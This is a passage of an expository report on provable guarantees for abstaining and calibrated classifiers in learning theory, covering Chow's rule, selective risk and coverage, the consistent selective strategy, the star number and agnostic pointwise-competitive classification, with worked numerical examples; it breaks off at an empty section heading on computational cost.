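# Provable guarantees for abstention and calibration in learning theory

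## What do abstention and calibration guarantees promise?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Some classifiers may also abstain, meaning they give no prediction on some inputs. Many attach a probability to each label to help users judge how far to rely on it. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples work on new cases, has theorems about both. An abstention guarantee bounds the error rate on the inputs a classifier answers, and usually also the share of inputs it answers. A calibration guarantee bounds the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

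Abstention entered learning theory through work on machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered characters damaged by poor printing or noise in the reading device, and worked out when a machine should abstain from identifying one. Much of the literature still calls this "rejecting" an input.

### The setting

In the simplest case, there are two labels, 0 and 1, and pairs (X, Y) of inputs and labels come from an unknown probability distribution. The true conditional probability η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. If η(x) = 0.7, the better answer is 1, but it is still wrong 30 per cent of the time. Training cannot remove this error, because the input x does not determine the label.

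The learner observes only a training sample, not η. The sample is a finite list of input-label pairs, which most theorems assume are independent draws from the distribution. The learner uses it to pick a classifier from a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers it may choose from. More flexible classes need more data, and the usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that output 1 above some cut-off on the number line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0.

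An abstaining classifier has two parts, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write as a pair (f, g). The function f is an ordinary classifier. The selection function g gives, for each input, the probability that the pair answers at all; usually that is 0 or 1, but the definition leaves room for a coin flip. Two numbers then describe the pair:

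- Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, or the average of g(X).
- Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that it answers: the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly, divided by coverage.

A classifier that answers 600 inputs out of 1,000 and gets 30 of those wrong has coverage 0.6 and selective risk 0.05.

For calibration, let f(x) be a number between 0 and 1, the stated probability that the label is 1. The forecaster f is calibrated if, for every probability a that it states, a fraction a of the inputs given that probability have label 1. The notion comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, point out that exact calibration cannot be achieved in practice, because it would require knowing some average of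 the labels exactly. Theorems therefore guarantee approximate calibration. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas require the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency to be at most ε with probability at least 1−α. Other results bound the average gap, called the calibration error.

### Three ways to pose the abstention problem

A classifier that abstains more can err less, so "abstain well" has no meaning until someone fixes the terms of the exchange.

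The first option is to penalize abstention. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, an abstention a loss of d, and a right answer a loss of 0, and the aim is to minimize the average, called the Chow loss. This suits cases where one can compare the two harms, such as a wrong diagnosis and a further medical test. Often one cannot, because the harms come in different units. A user may then prefer to cap the selective risk, say at 2 per cent, and maximize coverage under that cap. If the scarce resource is the staff who handle the abstentions, it makes sense to cap the abstention rate instead and minimize errors on the remaining cases. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) study this problem in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*.

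### Chow's rule

The priced version has a short solution. Fix an input x. Answering 1 costs 1−η(x) on average, since that is the probability that the label is 0. Answering 0 costs η(x). Abstaining costs d whatever the label. The Chow loss is an average over inputs, and the choice at one input does not constrain the choice at another, so the best rule takes the cheapest option at every input separately:

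- answer 1 if η(x) is above 1−d;
- answer 0 if η(x) is below d;
- otherwise abstain.

At the two thresholds, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss, so either is optimal. The abstention penalty d must be below 1/2 for the rule to matter, because choosing the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time. The penalty d is also the largest probability of error at which an answer is still worth giving.

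Suppose d = 0.2 and inputs fall into three groups. Half have η = 0.95, 30 per cent have η = 0.7, and 20 per cent have η = 0.5. A classifier that always answers 1 errs on 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.215 of all inputs, the lowest error rate possible without abstaining. Chow's rule answers only where η exceeds 0.8, which here means only on the first group. Its Chow loss is 0.5 × 0.05 for the errors plus 0.5 × 0.2 for the abstentions, or 0.125. Coverage is 0.5 and selective risk is 0.05. Abstaining on the third group alone would give a Chow loss of 0.155, so abstaining on the second group as well reduces the loss.

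In the capped versions, the decision at one input affects which decisions the cap allows at others, but an exchange argument still gives most of the solution. Suppose that a classifier answers some inputs with a 0.5 chance of error and skips an equal share of inputs with a 0.3 chance. Swapping the two reduces errors without changing coverage. The best classifier under either cap therefore answers the inputs with the lowest chance of error, up to some threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that, for any finite number of labels, all three problems have the same kind of solution, which combines the most accurate classifier with a cut-off on its probability of error at each input. If many inputs fall exactly at the cut-off, the classifier may have to answer a random portion of them to reach its cap. Shekhar and colleagues credit the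 solution for two labels and a capped abstention rate to Chow (1957), who implicitly assumed that inputs do not pile up at the cut-off in this way, and they extend it to arbitrary distributions.

In the example the solutions come out as follows.

| Terms | Inputs answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | all | 1 | 0.215 |
| Price d = 0.2 | the 0.95 group | 0.5 | 0.05 |
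| Selective risk at most 0.10 | the 0.95 group and 5/12 of the 0.7 group | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| Abstention rate at most 0.30 | the 0.95 group and 2/3 of the 0.7 group | 0.70 | 0.121 |

In the third row, selective risk is capped at 0.10, yet the classifier answers inputs on which it errs with probability 0.3, because the safe group pulls the average down. Franc and colleagues' formula implies that, in general, the cut-off on the probability of error at an input is never lower than the cap on selective risk and is often higher. Under Chow's rule, which instead sets a penalty d for abstaining, no answered input has more than a 0.2 chance of error when d = 0.2. Although the solutions have the same form, they therefore give different guarantees to the person behind a particular input.

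Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added a relation between the error rate and the abstention rate. As the penalty d for abstaining rises from 0, the abstention rate in the example falls by 0.5 when d passes 0.05, by 0.3 when d passes 0.3, and by 0.2 at 0.5. Multiplying each drop by the value of d at which it happens and adding the results gives 0.025 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.215, the error rate of the classifier that always answers. Stopping the sum at a smaller d gives the share of wrong answers at that d. One can thus compute the optimal rule's error rate from its abstention rates alone, without labels, provided that the η in the rule is the true one.

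### Why calibration alone is weak

Chow's rule needs η, but a calibrated forecast can be far from η. Gupta and colleagues show that a forecaster is calibrated exactly when it sorts inputs into groups, whatever the criterion, and states the true share of 1s in each group. If every input is its own group, the forecast is η itself, but a forecaster that puts all inputs in one group and always states the base rate, the overall share of 1s, is also perfectly calibrated.

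In the example, the base rate is 0.785. A forecaster that predicts 0.785 for every input is calibrated but cannot distinguish the inputs with η = 0.95 from those with η = 0.5. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule applied to this forecast abstains on every input because 0.785 is below 0.8, and its Chow loss is 0.2. With d = 0.25, it answers every input and its loss is 0.215, compared with 0.15 using the true η. No value of d makes it answer some inputs and abstain on others.

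An intermediate forecaster that states 0.95 for the first group and the average, 0.62, for the other two is also calibrated. At d = 0.2 it leads to exactly the same decisions as η. At d = 0.35 the threshold is 0.65, and η leads to answering for the middle group, but the forecast of 0.62 is just too low and leads to abstaining. Whether a calibrated forecast is fine enough therefore depends on d.

Calibration limits the selective risk, but it doesn't guarantee how many inputs get an answer. If a calibrated forecaster answers 1 only where it states a probability above 0.8, at most 20 per cent of those answers are wrong, because the stated probabilities match the frequencies in each group. The capped problems depend instead on the order of the inputs. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the three groups are enough to decide which to answer first, even though they are not probabilities, but someone still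 has to find the right cut-off. A model can get the probabilities right and the ordering wrong, or the reverse, so a theorem about one need not help with the other.

Every guarantee in this area can be met trivially. A classifier that never answers makes no errors, a forecaster that always predicts the base rate is calibrated, and a prediction set (a list of labels given in place of a single one) always contains the true label if it lists every label. A bound on errors is therefore of little use without a second number, such as the coverage, the fineness of the forecast, or the size of the set. Sometimes this second number has to be poor. Gupta and colleagues calculate that if η is 0.5 everywhere, sets that contain the true label 95 per cent of the time must list both labels on at least 90 per cent of inputs, even if η is known exactly.

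### How to read a guarantee

A guarantee of "95 per cent" can mean different things in different theorems, depending on what the probability ranges over. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a form that is standard in learning theory: with probability at least 1−δ, the selective risk is below one bound and the coverage is above another. Here δ limits the chance of drawing a training sample so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails, while the selective risk measures errors on new inputs after training. For example, "with probability 0.99, selective risk at most 0.02" means that the bound may fail for up to one training sample in a hundred, and that the classifier from any other sample errs on at most 2 per cent of the inputs it answers.

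Other theorems use a single probability that covers the training sample and the test input together. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for building prediction sets, typically guarantees in this sense that the set contains the true label with probability 0.95. (That literature calls this probability "coverage"; this report calls it the inclusion rate, since coverage already means the share of inputs answered.) *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, a paper from 2023, explains the limits of such a guarantee. It bounds the failure rate at 5 per cent only on average over training samples, so a method could fail on every input after 5 per cent of samples and on none after the rest. A user who trains once would like to know that the sets from that particular sample are sound. A guarantee that holds for most training samples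 is stronger, and it rules this case out.

The same question arises over test inputs. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for a drug's likely effect, using a method that is right 95 per cent of the time. If this holds only on average over patients, the ranges could be wrong for everyone under 25, provided they are right for more than 95 per cent of older patients. A 22-year-old patient therefore has reason to want a per-input guarantee, which holds for patients with exactly her characteristics.

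Useful per-input guarantees require assumptions about the distribution of the data. A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution, given only that the examples are independent draws from it or, more weakly, exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a known result that, for numerical outcomes, a distribution-free method with a per-input guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that recur with positive probability. Most inputs never occur twice, so the sample provides information about the label at a new x only through nearby inputs, and without some assumption of smoothness those may provide none.

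A weaker requirement is that the method be right 95 per cent of the time within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5 per cent on average over all patients. Failures then make up at most 0.5 per cent of all cases, so even if they all fall in one such group, they make up at most 5 per cent of it. This makes the ranges very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does essentially better if the guarantee must cover every possible group of that size. They do obtain useful methods for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, such as patients who are similar in some measurable way. How much wider the ranges must be then depends on the collection's VC dimension.

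Finally, the guarantees rest on different assumptions. El-Yaniv and Wiener work in the realizable case, where some classifier in the hypothesis class makes no errors. This is a strong assumption, and it fails in the example above, where 5 per cent of labels go the other way even in the safest group. But under this assumption, they ask for bounds that hold for every distribution of inputs. They picture a game in which the learner commits to an algorithm and an adversary who knows the choice then picks the distribution and the true classifier. In the agnostic case there may be no perfect classifier, so the learner competes with the best one in the class, which may itself be poor. Conformal methods assume only exchangeability and work with any underlying model, but their guarantee holds only on average over inputs.

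Chow's rule makes the strongest assumption of all, that η is known. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe his papers as solutions for fully known distributions, and Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (2025) attaches the same condition to the rule. A learner has at most an estimate η̂, and good estimates take a lot of data. Shekhar and colleagues analyse an estimate built by averaging labels over small cubes of the input space. If η changes at a bounded rate and inputs have ten numerical features, their bound on the error of η̂ shrinks roughly as the twelfth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many examples. Under a cap on abstentions, the learner must also estimate the cut-off, because that too depends on the unknown distribution. The derivation of Chow's rule does not cover what happens when η̂ replaces η.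 A theorem about an actual learner has to start from something the learner can have, and such theorems differ mostly in what they start from.

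## When can an abstaining classifier be guaranteed never to err?

If the hypothesis class contains a perfect classifier (the realizable assumption), we can build an abstaining classifier whose selective risk is exactly zero. The number of inputs it answers is harder to determine, and depends on the hypothesis class and sometimes on the distribution of inputs.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, gave an early definition of this guarantee. They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces outputs "Yes" only on positive instances and "No" only on negative ones. The program can also output "I don't know". To exclude programs that never answer, they also require the algorithm to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1−δ over the training sample, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Their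 algorithm learns complicated logical rules, such as the tax definition of a dependent, from a teacher who breaks the rule into small steps. For each step, it lists every simple formula that fits the examples and treats the step's value as known only where all of them agree.

### The consistent selective strategy

El-Yaniv and Wiener study the same idea for any hypothesis class, under the name "consistent selective strategy". It works as follows.

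1. Form the version space, which consists of the classifiers in the class that agree with every training label.
2. For a new input x, compare the labels that the members of the version space give to x.
3. If they all give the same label, answer with it. Otherwise abstain.

The inputs on which at least two members differ make up the disagreement region. Coverage is 1 minus the probability of this region.

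The true classifier agrees with every training label, so it belongs to the version space. Wherever all members of the version space agree, they agree with the true classifier, so the abstaining classifier makes no error when it answers. This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for every training sample and every distribution, even if the examples are not independent. The δ in the theorems below therefore concerns only coverage. The argument also holds at each input separately, so it gives the per-input guarantee that the 22-year-old patient wanted, but it assumes realizability.

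In the realizable case, η(x) is 0 or 1 at every input, so Chow's rule with the true η would never abstain. The consistent selective strategy abstains only because the learner has not seen enough examples to identify the true classifier. It also uses no confidence score. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the optimal selection function does not come from the usual practice of thresholding one.

No other strategy with guaranteed zero error has more coverage. Suppose another strategy answers some input x₀ on which two members of the version space, h₁ and h₂, disagree, and that its answer matches h₁. Since h₂ also fits the training labels, it could be the true hypothesis. Under a distribution that puts a small probability ε on x₀ and spreads the rest evenly over the m training inputs, with labels from h₂, there is a positive probability of drawing the same training sample again. The strategy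 then produces the same classifier as before, which errs on x₀. Its selective risk is therefore above zero, which contradicts the guarantee.

The argument works only if the rival's guarantee holds with certainty, for every distribution and every true classifier in the class. A learner may be able to answer more often if its guarantee is allowed a small chance of failing because of a bad training sample, or if it can use some information about the distribution.

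### Coverage for a finite class

For a class F with finitely many classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1−δ the strategy's coverage is at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m,

where |F| is the number of classifiers and m the number of training examples. (If there are fewer possible inputs than classifiers, the number of inputs can replace |F|.)

The proof covers every subset of F whose members all agree on less than a fraction 1−ε of inputs. The version space can contain such a subset only if all m training inputs fall where its members agree, because an input on which they differ would eliminate at least one of them. This has probability at most (1−ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|F| such subsets, so the probability that the version space contains any of them is at most 2^|F| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

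With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the strategy abstains on at most 7 per cent of inputs. For a learner that always answers, using any classifier from the version space, the standard bound on the error rate is much smaller, at (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/m, or 0.1 per cent. This bound depends on |F| only through its logarithm because each consistent classifier is probably accurate. But different classifiers may err on different inputs, and any disagreement causes an abstention, so the small error regions can add up to a large region of disagreement. Rivest and Sloan's algorithm has to allow for the same effect. For a rule taught in l steps with K candidate formulas per step, the algorithm makes each surviving candidate accurate to within ε/(lK) to keep the total rate of "I don't know" below ε.

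One might suspect that a cleverer proof would replace |F| by its logarithm here too, but El-Yaniv and Wiener rule this out. Their example uses singletons, classifiers that each label one input 1 and all others 0. The distribution has |F| rare inputs, one for each classifier, and one common input. Suppose the sample contains at most half of the rare inputs and misses the one whose true label is 1. Every label in it is then 0, and each rare input eliminates only the classifier that would have labelled it 1. At least half of the classifiers remain, and each disputes its own input. It follows that for δ up to 1/4, with probability at least δ, coverage is at most

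1 − (|F| − (16/3) ln(1/(1−2δ)))/(8m).

For the numbers above, the classifier abstains on at least 1.2 per cent of inputs for one training sample in twenty. The two bounds differ by a constant factor of about 5.5. This lower limit on abstention applies to every zero-error classifier, because none has more coverage than this one.

Ordinary classes can contain singletons. Suppose inputs have 20 yes/no features and the class contains all conjunctions, such as "feature 3 and not feature 8". A conjunction that specifies all 20 features is true of exactly one input, so the class includes a singleton for each of the roughly one million possible inputs. If the true function is one of these singletons and inputs are uniform, 10,000 examples will almost certainly all have label 0. The zero-error strategy can then answer only the inputs it has already seen, which are less than 1 per cent of the total,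 while a learner that always answers 0 is wrong on just one input in roughly a million.

A consistent classifier errs only in the disagreement region, so one can also answer some inputs there and accept a few errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse the simplest version, which answers each disputed input with probability α. Setting α = 0 gives the zero-error strategy, and α = 1 gives ordinary learning. In the example with 1,000 classifiers, answering half of the disputed inputs roughly halves the bound on selective risk, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. Because the choice is random, it does not favour easier inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also suggest taking any other abstention rule and letting it abstain only inside the disagreement region. In the realizable case this adds coverage without adding errors, and they report that it improved the common rule of abstaining near a linear classifier's boundary.

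### Thresholds and intervals

For the many classes that are infinite, the bound in terms of |F| gives no guarantee. Two classes on the interval from 0 to 1, with uniform inputs, behave in opposite ways.

A threshold classifier outputs 1 at or above some cut-off t and 0 below it. After m examples, t must lie between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Every threshold in that gap is consistent with the examples, so the strategy abstains inside the gap and answers everywhere else.

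The expected length of the gap is easy to compute. The distance from t to the nearest training input on its right exceeds u when all m inputs miss a stretch of length u, which has probability (1−u)^m. Integrating from 0 to 1−t gives an expected distance of (1 − t^(m+1))/(m+1). Adding the left side gives

(2 − t^(m+1) − (1−t)^(m+1))/(m+1),

which is very close to 2/(m+1) unless t is near an end. The m inputs cut the interval into m+1 pieces with average length 1/(m+1), but a fixed point is more likely to fall in a long piece than in a short one, which explains the factor of 2.

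With 99 examples, the strategy abstains on about 2 per cent of inputs. A learner that must answer everywhere could put its threshold in the middle of the gap and would err on about 0.5 per cent. Under the Chow loss, abstaining is better if the penalty d for each abstention is below about 0.25.

An interval classifier outputs 1 between two end points and 0 elsewhere. The class of interval classifiers has a VC dimension of only 2, because intervals can label two points in every way but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1. Suppose the true interval is so short that no training input falls in it. Every training label is then 0, which rules out every interval that contains a training input but leaves every interval that contains none. Any unseen x is inside some of the remaining intervals and outside others, so a classifier that must never err has to abstain on it. The classifier can answer only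 on the m training inputs, which have probability zero under a uniform distribution, so its coverage is zero.

More data helps for a fixed interval of positive length. Once several examples fall inside it, the only disputed inputs are in two gaps, one at each end, with a total expected length of about 4/(m+1). But the amount of data this takes depends on the interval's length, which is unknown beforehand. If the true interval has length 0.001, there is still a 37 per cent chance after 1,000 examples that none has label 1, even though a learner that always answers 0 would err on only 0.1 per cent of inputs. A distribution-free guarantee must give a coverage for each m that holds for every true interval, and for any m some intervals are too short for it to hold.

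### The star number

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced the star number, the property that separates these classes. The star number is the largest s for which there are inputs x₁, …, xₛ and a classifier h₀ in the class such that, for each i, another classifier hᵢ in the class differs from h₀ at xᵢ and at no other input in the list. If h₀ is the true classifier, the learner needs the label of xᵢ to rule out hᵢ, because h₀ and hᵢ agree on every other input in the list.

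Thresholds have star number 2, attained with one input on each side of the cut-off. With three inputs, two would be on the same side, and moving the cut-off past the farther one would also change the label of the nearer one. Intervals have an infinite star number. For any number of distinct inputs, let h₀ be an interval that misses them all, and let hᵢ be an interval that contains xᵢ and none of the others.

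A star of s inputs requires only s+1 of their 2^s possible labellings, so the star number is at least the VC dimension. It can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

If the star number is infinite, distribution-free coverage is impossible. For any sample size m, we can choose a star with s points, where s is much larger than m. Suppose the inputs are uniform over these points and h₀ is the truth. The sample contains at most m of the points. At each point xᵢ that it misses, h₀ and hᵢ are both consistent with the sample but disagree, so a classifier that never errs must abstain. Coverage is therefore at most m/s, which we can make arbitrarily small by choosing a larger s.

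A finite star number is also sufficient. Hanneke (2015) proves in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that, for every distribution, the disagreement region has probability at most of order (s + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1−δ. With the constants from his proof, the bound is (21s + 16 ln(3/δ))/m. For thresholds with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 1.1 per cent, compared with a true average of 0.02 per cent for interior cut-offs under uniform inputs. The constants are clearly loose, but the bound does not depend on the number of classifiers in the class. A thousand thresholds on a grid still have star number 2, so the bound remains 1.1 per cent, while the finite-class bound gave 7 per cent for a thousand classifiers. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) restates the result for a stream of T independent examples. The worst-case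 number of abstentions grows more slowly than T exactly when s is finite, and is then at most about s log T.

Extra knowledge can make the star number finite. Hanneke and Yang show that if the true interval is known to have length at least w, then s lies between about 2/w and 2/w + 2. Inputs spaced slightly more than w/2 apart form such a star, since an interval of length w centred on one of them excludes its neighbours. For w = 0.01, the constants in Hanneke's proof bound abstention at 4.3 per cent of inputs after 100,000 examples.

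| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Distribution-free zero-error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | tends to 1 |
| Intervals of length at least w in [0,1], w small | 2 | about 2/w | tends to 1, once m is well above 2/w |
| All intervals | 2 | infinite | none |
| Linear classifiers in the plane | 3 | infinite | none |

An infinite star number can leave a zero-error learner with no coverage, but it affects a learner that always answers much less. Hanneke shows that for a class of finite VC dimension, every consistent learner then still has a distribution-free error bound of order log(m)/m, instead of 1/m. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) lists a similar split when the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. In the realizable case, thresholds on the natural numbers have rate 1/m and singletons have rate log(m)/m.

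### When the distribution is kind

The star number describes the worst distribution. A particular distribution may be much easier, and the disagreement coefficient measures how hard it is. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) traces the coefficient to Hanneke's 2007 work on active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. An active learner gains nothing from labelling an input if the version space already agrees on its label, so the size of the disagreement region governs how many labels the learner needs, just as it governs coverage here.

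The disagreement coefficient θ is defined using the classifiers in the class that differ from the true one on at most a share r of inputs. It is the largest value, over all r above some minimum r₀, of the probability of the region where any of these classifiers disagree, divided by r. It depends on the inputs and the true classifier, and *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) notes that one common version does not involve the distribution of labels.

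For thresholds with uniform inputs, classifiers within distance r have cut-offs between t−r and t+r, so the region where they disagree has length 2r and θ is 2. For a true interval of length w, when r is less than w, classifiers within distance r can shift either end by up to r, so the region has length 4r. Once r reaches w, these classifiers include tiny intervals located anywhere, so the region covers every input. θ is therefore the larger of 4 and 1/w, apart from effects at the ends of the line.

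The disagreement coefficient θ turns an error bound into a coverage bound. For a class of finite VC dimension, with high probability, every classifier in the version space has error at most some r of order log(m)/m, so the strategy abstains with probability at most θr. The VC dimension controls how often each consistent classifier errs, while θ controls how widely their errors spread over different inputs. Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest possible θ, over all distributions and all true classifiers, equals the star number.

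### Linear classifiers

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the zero-error strategy can fail completely for linear classifiers, which divide the input space with a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. They place inputs uniformly on two circular arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, and label them with a line that passes between the arcs. Because the arcs curve, a line can separate any new point from all the training points on its own arc and leave it on the same side as the whole of the other arc. Both labels are then consistent with the sample, so the strategy abstains on every point except the training points, and coverage is zero for every sample size m.

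Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, describe an even simpler obstacle, which they credit to Dasgupta. A line can separate any one of n points on a circle from the others, so the points form a star of size n. Restricting the line's direction to a finite list removes this obstacle, but restricting it to a continuous range does not, however narrow the range. With a single fixed direction, linear classifiers are thresholds, and each direction can contribute at most two points to a star, so the star number for D directions is at most 2D. Decision stumps, which compare one feature with a cut-off, have as many directions as there are features, so distribution-free zero-error coverage is possible for them.

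El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain a positive result for unrestricted linear classifiers by assuming that inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, whose parameters the learner need not know. The proof uses the version space compression set, the smallest part of the training sample that gives the same version space as the whole. For thresholds, this set is the two inputs on either side of the gap. For linear classifiers, it can include only training points at the corners of the convex hull of their class, because a line with all the corners on one side also has the interior points on that side. With Gaussian inputs in k dimensions, the expected number of corners grows only like (log m)^(k−1), whereas on the arcs every training point is a corner.

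Their bound says that with probability at least 1−δ, coverage is at least

1 − O((log m)^(k²) / (m δ^((k+3)/2))).

They call this a powerful result and a strong indication that the strategy could be useful in practice. The coverage tends to 1 as m grows, but the bound is very weak at realistic sample sizes. With two features, δ = 0.05 and the hidden constant set to 1, the subtracted term stays above 1 until m reaches about 250 million. With five features, the factor (log m)^25 alone exceeds m until m is around 10^52.

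Much of this weakness comes from the proof. Hanneke explains that later work treated the disagreement region as reconstructible from the compression set, which gives an abstention bound nearly proportional to the size of that set. With the Gaussian corner count, and constants again set to 1, this bound is roughly 0.3 per cent for two features, a million examples and δ = 0.05. In a given case, anyone with fresh unlabelled inputs can estimate the abstention rate without either bound by running the strategy on them and counting the abstentions, because coverage depends only on inputs.

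El-Yaniv and Wiener avoid listing the infinitely many linear classifiers in the version space by waiting until a test input x arrives. They add x to the training set with label 1 and check whether some linear classifier fits all the labels, then repeat the check with label 0.

- If both tests succeed, two consistent classifiers disagree on x, and the strategy abstains.
- If only one succeeds, every consistent classifier gives x that label, and the strategy answers with it.

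This reproduces the consistent selective strategy exactly. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a separability test whose worst-case running time is proportional to mr³, where r is at most the number of features plus one. The computation must be repeated for every test input, and the whole training set has to stay in memory.

If both tests fail, no linear classifier fits the training set and the realizable assumption is false. The assumption can also be false when a test succeeds, because a small sample may be separable even though no linear classifier labels every point correctly. The consistent classifiers can then agree on a wrong label. A single mislabelled example can cause the same error by removing the true classifier from the version space while leaving others that fit.

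## What can be guaranteed when labels are noisy or no classifier in the class is perfect?

The hypothesis class may contain no perfect classifier, either because it excludes the true function or because the labels are noisy, as in the earlier example with three groups of inputs (η = 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5). In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener accept that zero error is generally unattainable and ask what can be guaranteed instead. Possible guarantees are that the learner agrees with the best classifier in its class whenever it answers, that its Chow loss is low, or that it makes few errors of each kind.

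### Matching the best classifier in the class

Let R(f) be the error rate of a classifier f that answers every input, and let f* be the classifier in the class with the lowest R. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, call an abstaining classifier pointwise-competitive if it agrees with f* on every input it answers. The 2011 paper asked only for a selective risk no higher than that of f* on the same inputs, but the same strategy delivers both:

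1. Find f̂, the classifier in the class with the lowest training error.
2. Keep every classifier whose training error is within a slack s of f̂'s.
3. Answer an input if all the kept classifiers agree on it, and abstain otherwise.

With perfect labels and no slack, this is the consistent selective strategy. Noise makes the slack necessary, because a lucky rival can beat f* on the training sample. The 2011 paper sets

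s = 4 √(2(D ln(2em/D) + ln(8/δ))/m),

where D is the VC dimension and m the number of training examples. A standard bound says that, with probability at least 1−δ/2, the training errors of f* and f̂ are both within s/2 of their true error rates. In that case f* is among the kept classifiers, so wherever they all agree, they agree with f*. This part of the guarantee needs independent examples and a finite VC dimension, but it assumes nothing about the noise.

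The slack is large, however. For lines in the plane (D = 3), 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.33, so the learner has to keep every line whose training error is within 33 percentage points of the minimum. These lines will disagree about a great many inputs.

### The Bernstein condition

Whether the strategy answers much depends on how similar the near-best classifiers are. The Bernstein condition says that a classifier with an error rate close to the best must also give the same answers as f* on nearly all inputs. In symbols, there are constants B ≥ 1 and 0 < β ≤ 1 such that every f in the class satisfies

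Pr(f(X) ≠ f*(X)) ≤ B (R(f) − R(f*))^β.

Suppose a threshold determines the labels, except that 10 per cent of them flip at random. On inputs where another threshold disagrees with the true one, it errs 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the true threshold. Its excess error is therefore 0.8 times the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so the condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1.25.

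The coverage bound follows in three steps. With high probability, every kept classifier has a true error rate within 2s of the best. By the Bernstein condition, it then differs from f* on at most a share B(2s)^β of inputs. The disagreement coefficient θ converts this into a bound on the region where any of the kept classifiers differ. With probability at least 1−δ, the classifier is pointwise-competitive and its coverage is at least

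1 − θB(2s)^β.

The bound on abstentions shrinks roughly as 1/√m when β = 1, because s does, and more slowly when β is smaller. For the noisy thresholds above, where θ is 2, guaranteeing at most 10 per cent abstentions at δ = 0.05 takes about 1.7 million examples. Without noise, Hanneke's bound reaches 10 per cent after about 1,100 examples.

The earlier results on linear classifiers carry over in part. Since θ does not depend on the noise, Wiener and El-Yaniv can relabel every input with f*'s prediction, which makes the problem realizable, and reuse the bound for mixtures of Gaussians. The abstention rate is then at most of order B(polylog(m) ln(1/δ)/m)^(β/2), where polylog(m) is some power of log m.

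It is less clear how often the Bernstein condition holds. Wiener and El-Yaniv say that it arises in many natural situations, for example when η is bounded away from 1/2. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, say that bounding η away from 1/2 implies the condition only if the class contains the classifier that always picks the more likely label. They add that when the class excludes this classifier, nobody knows of a natural situation in which the condition holds.

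The strategy can abstain for a long time even when the class contains only two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0", and the labels have no noise. If 50.1 per cent of inputs have label 1, the two error rates differ by only 0.002, but the classifiers disagree on every input, so with β = 1 the constant B must be at least 500. The strategy then abstains on every input until the slack falls below about 0.002, which takes around 200 million examples.

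### The best classifier may be wrong

Pointwise competitiveness does not guarantee that f* is right. For example, suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label is 1 below 0.05, 0 from 0.05 to 0.5, and 1 above 0.5. No threshold classifier can match these labels everywhere. The best threshold, f*, cuts at 0.5 and errs on every input below 0.05.

The Bernstein condition holds here, with β = 1 and B = 1.25, so with enough data the kept thresholds all lie near 0.5 and give label 0 to inputs below 0.05. The strategy answers these inputs and gets every one wrong, while it abstains near 0.5, where f* makes no errors. If it abstains on 10 per cent of inputs, its selective risk is 0.05/0.9, or 5.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for f* without abstaining. More data doesn't remove these errors, because no threshold classifier labels every input correctly.

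In general, the selective risk is at most R(f*) divided by the coverage, so we need separate evidence that R(f*) is small before concluding that answers are usually right. The guarantee protects against choosing the wrong classifier from the class because of an unrepresentative sample, but not against choosing the wrong class of classifiers.

### The computational cost

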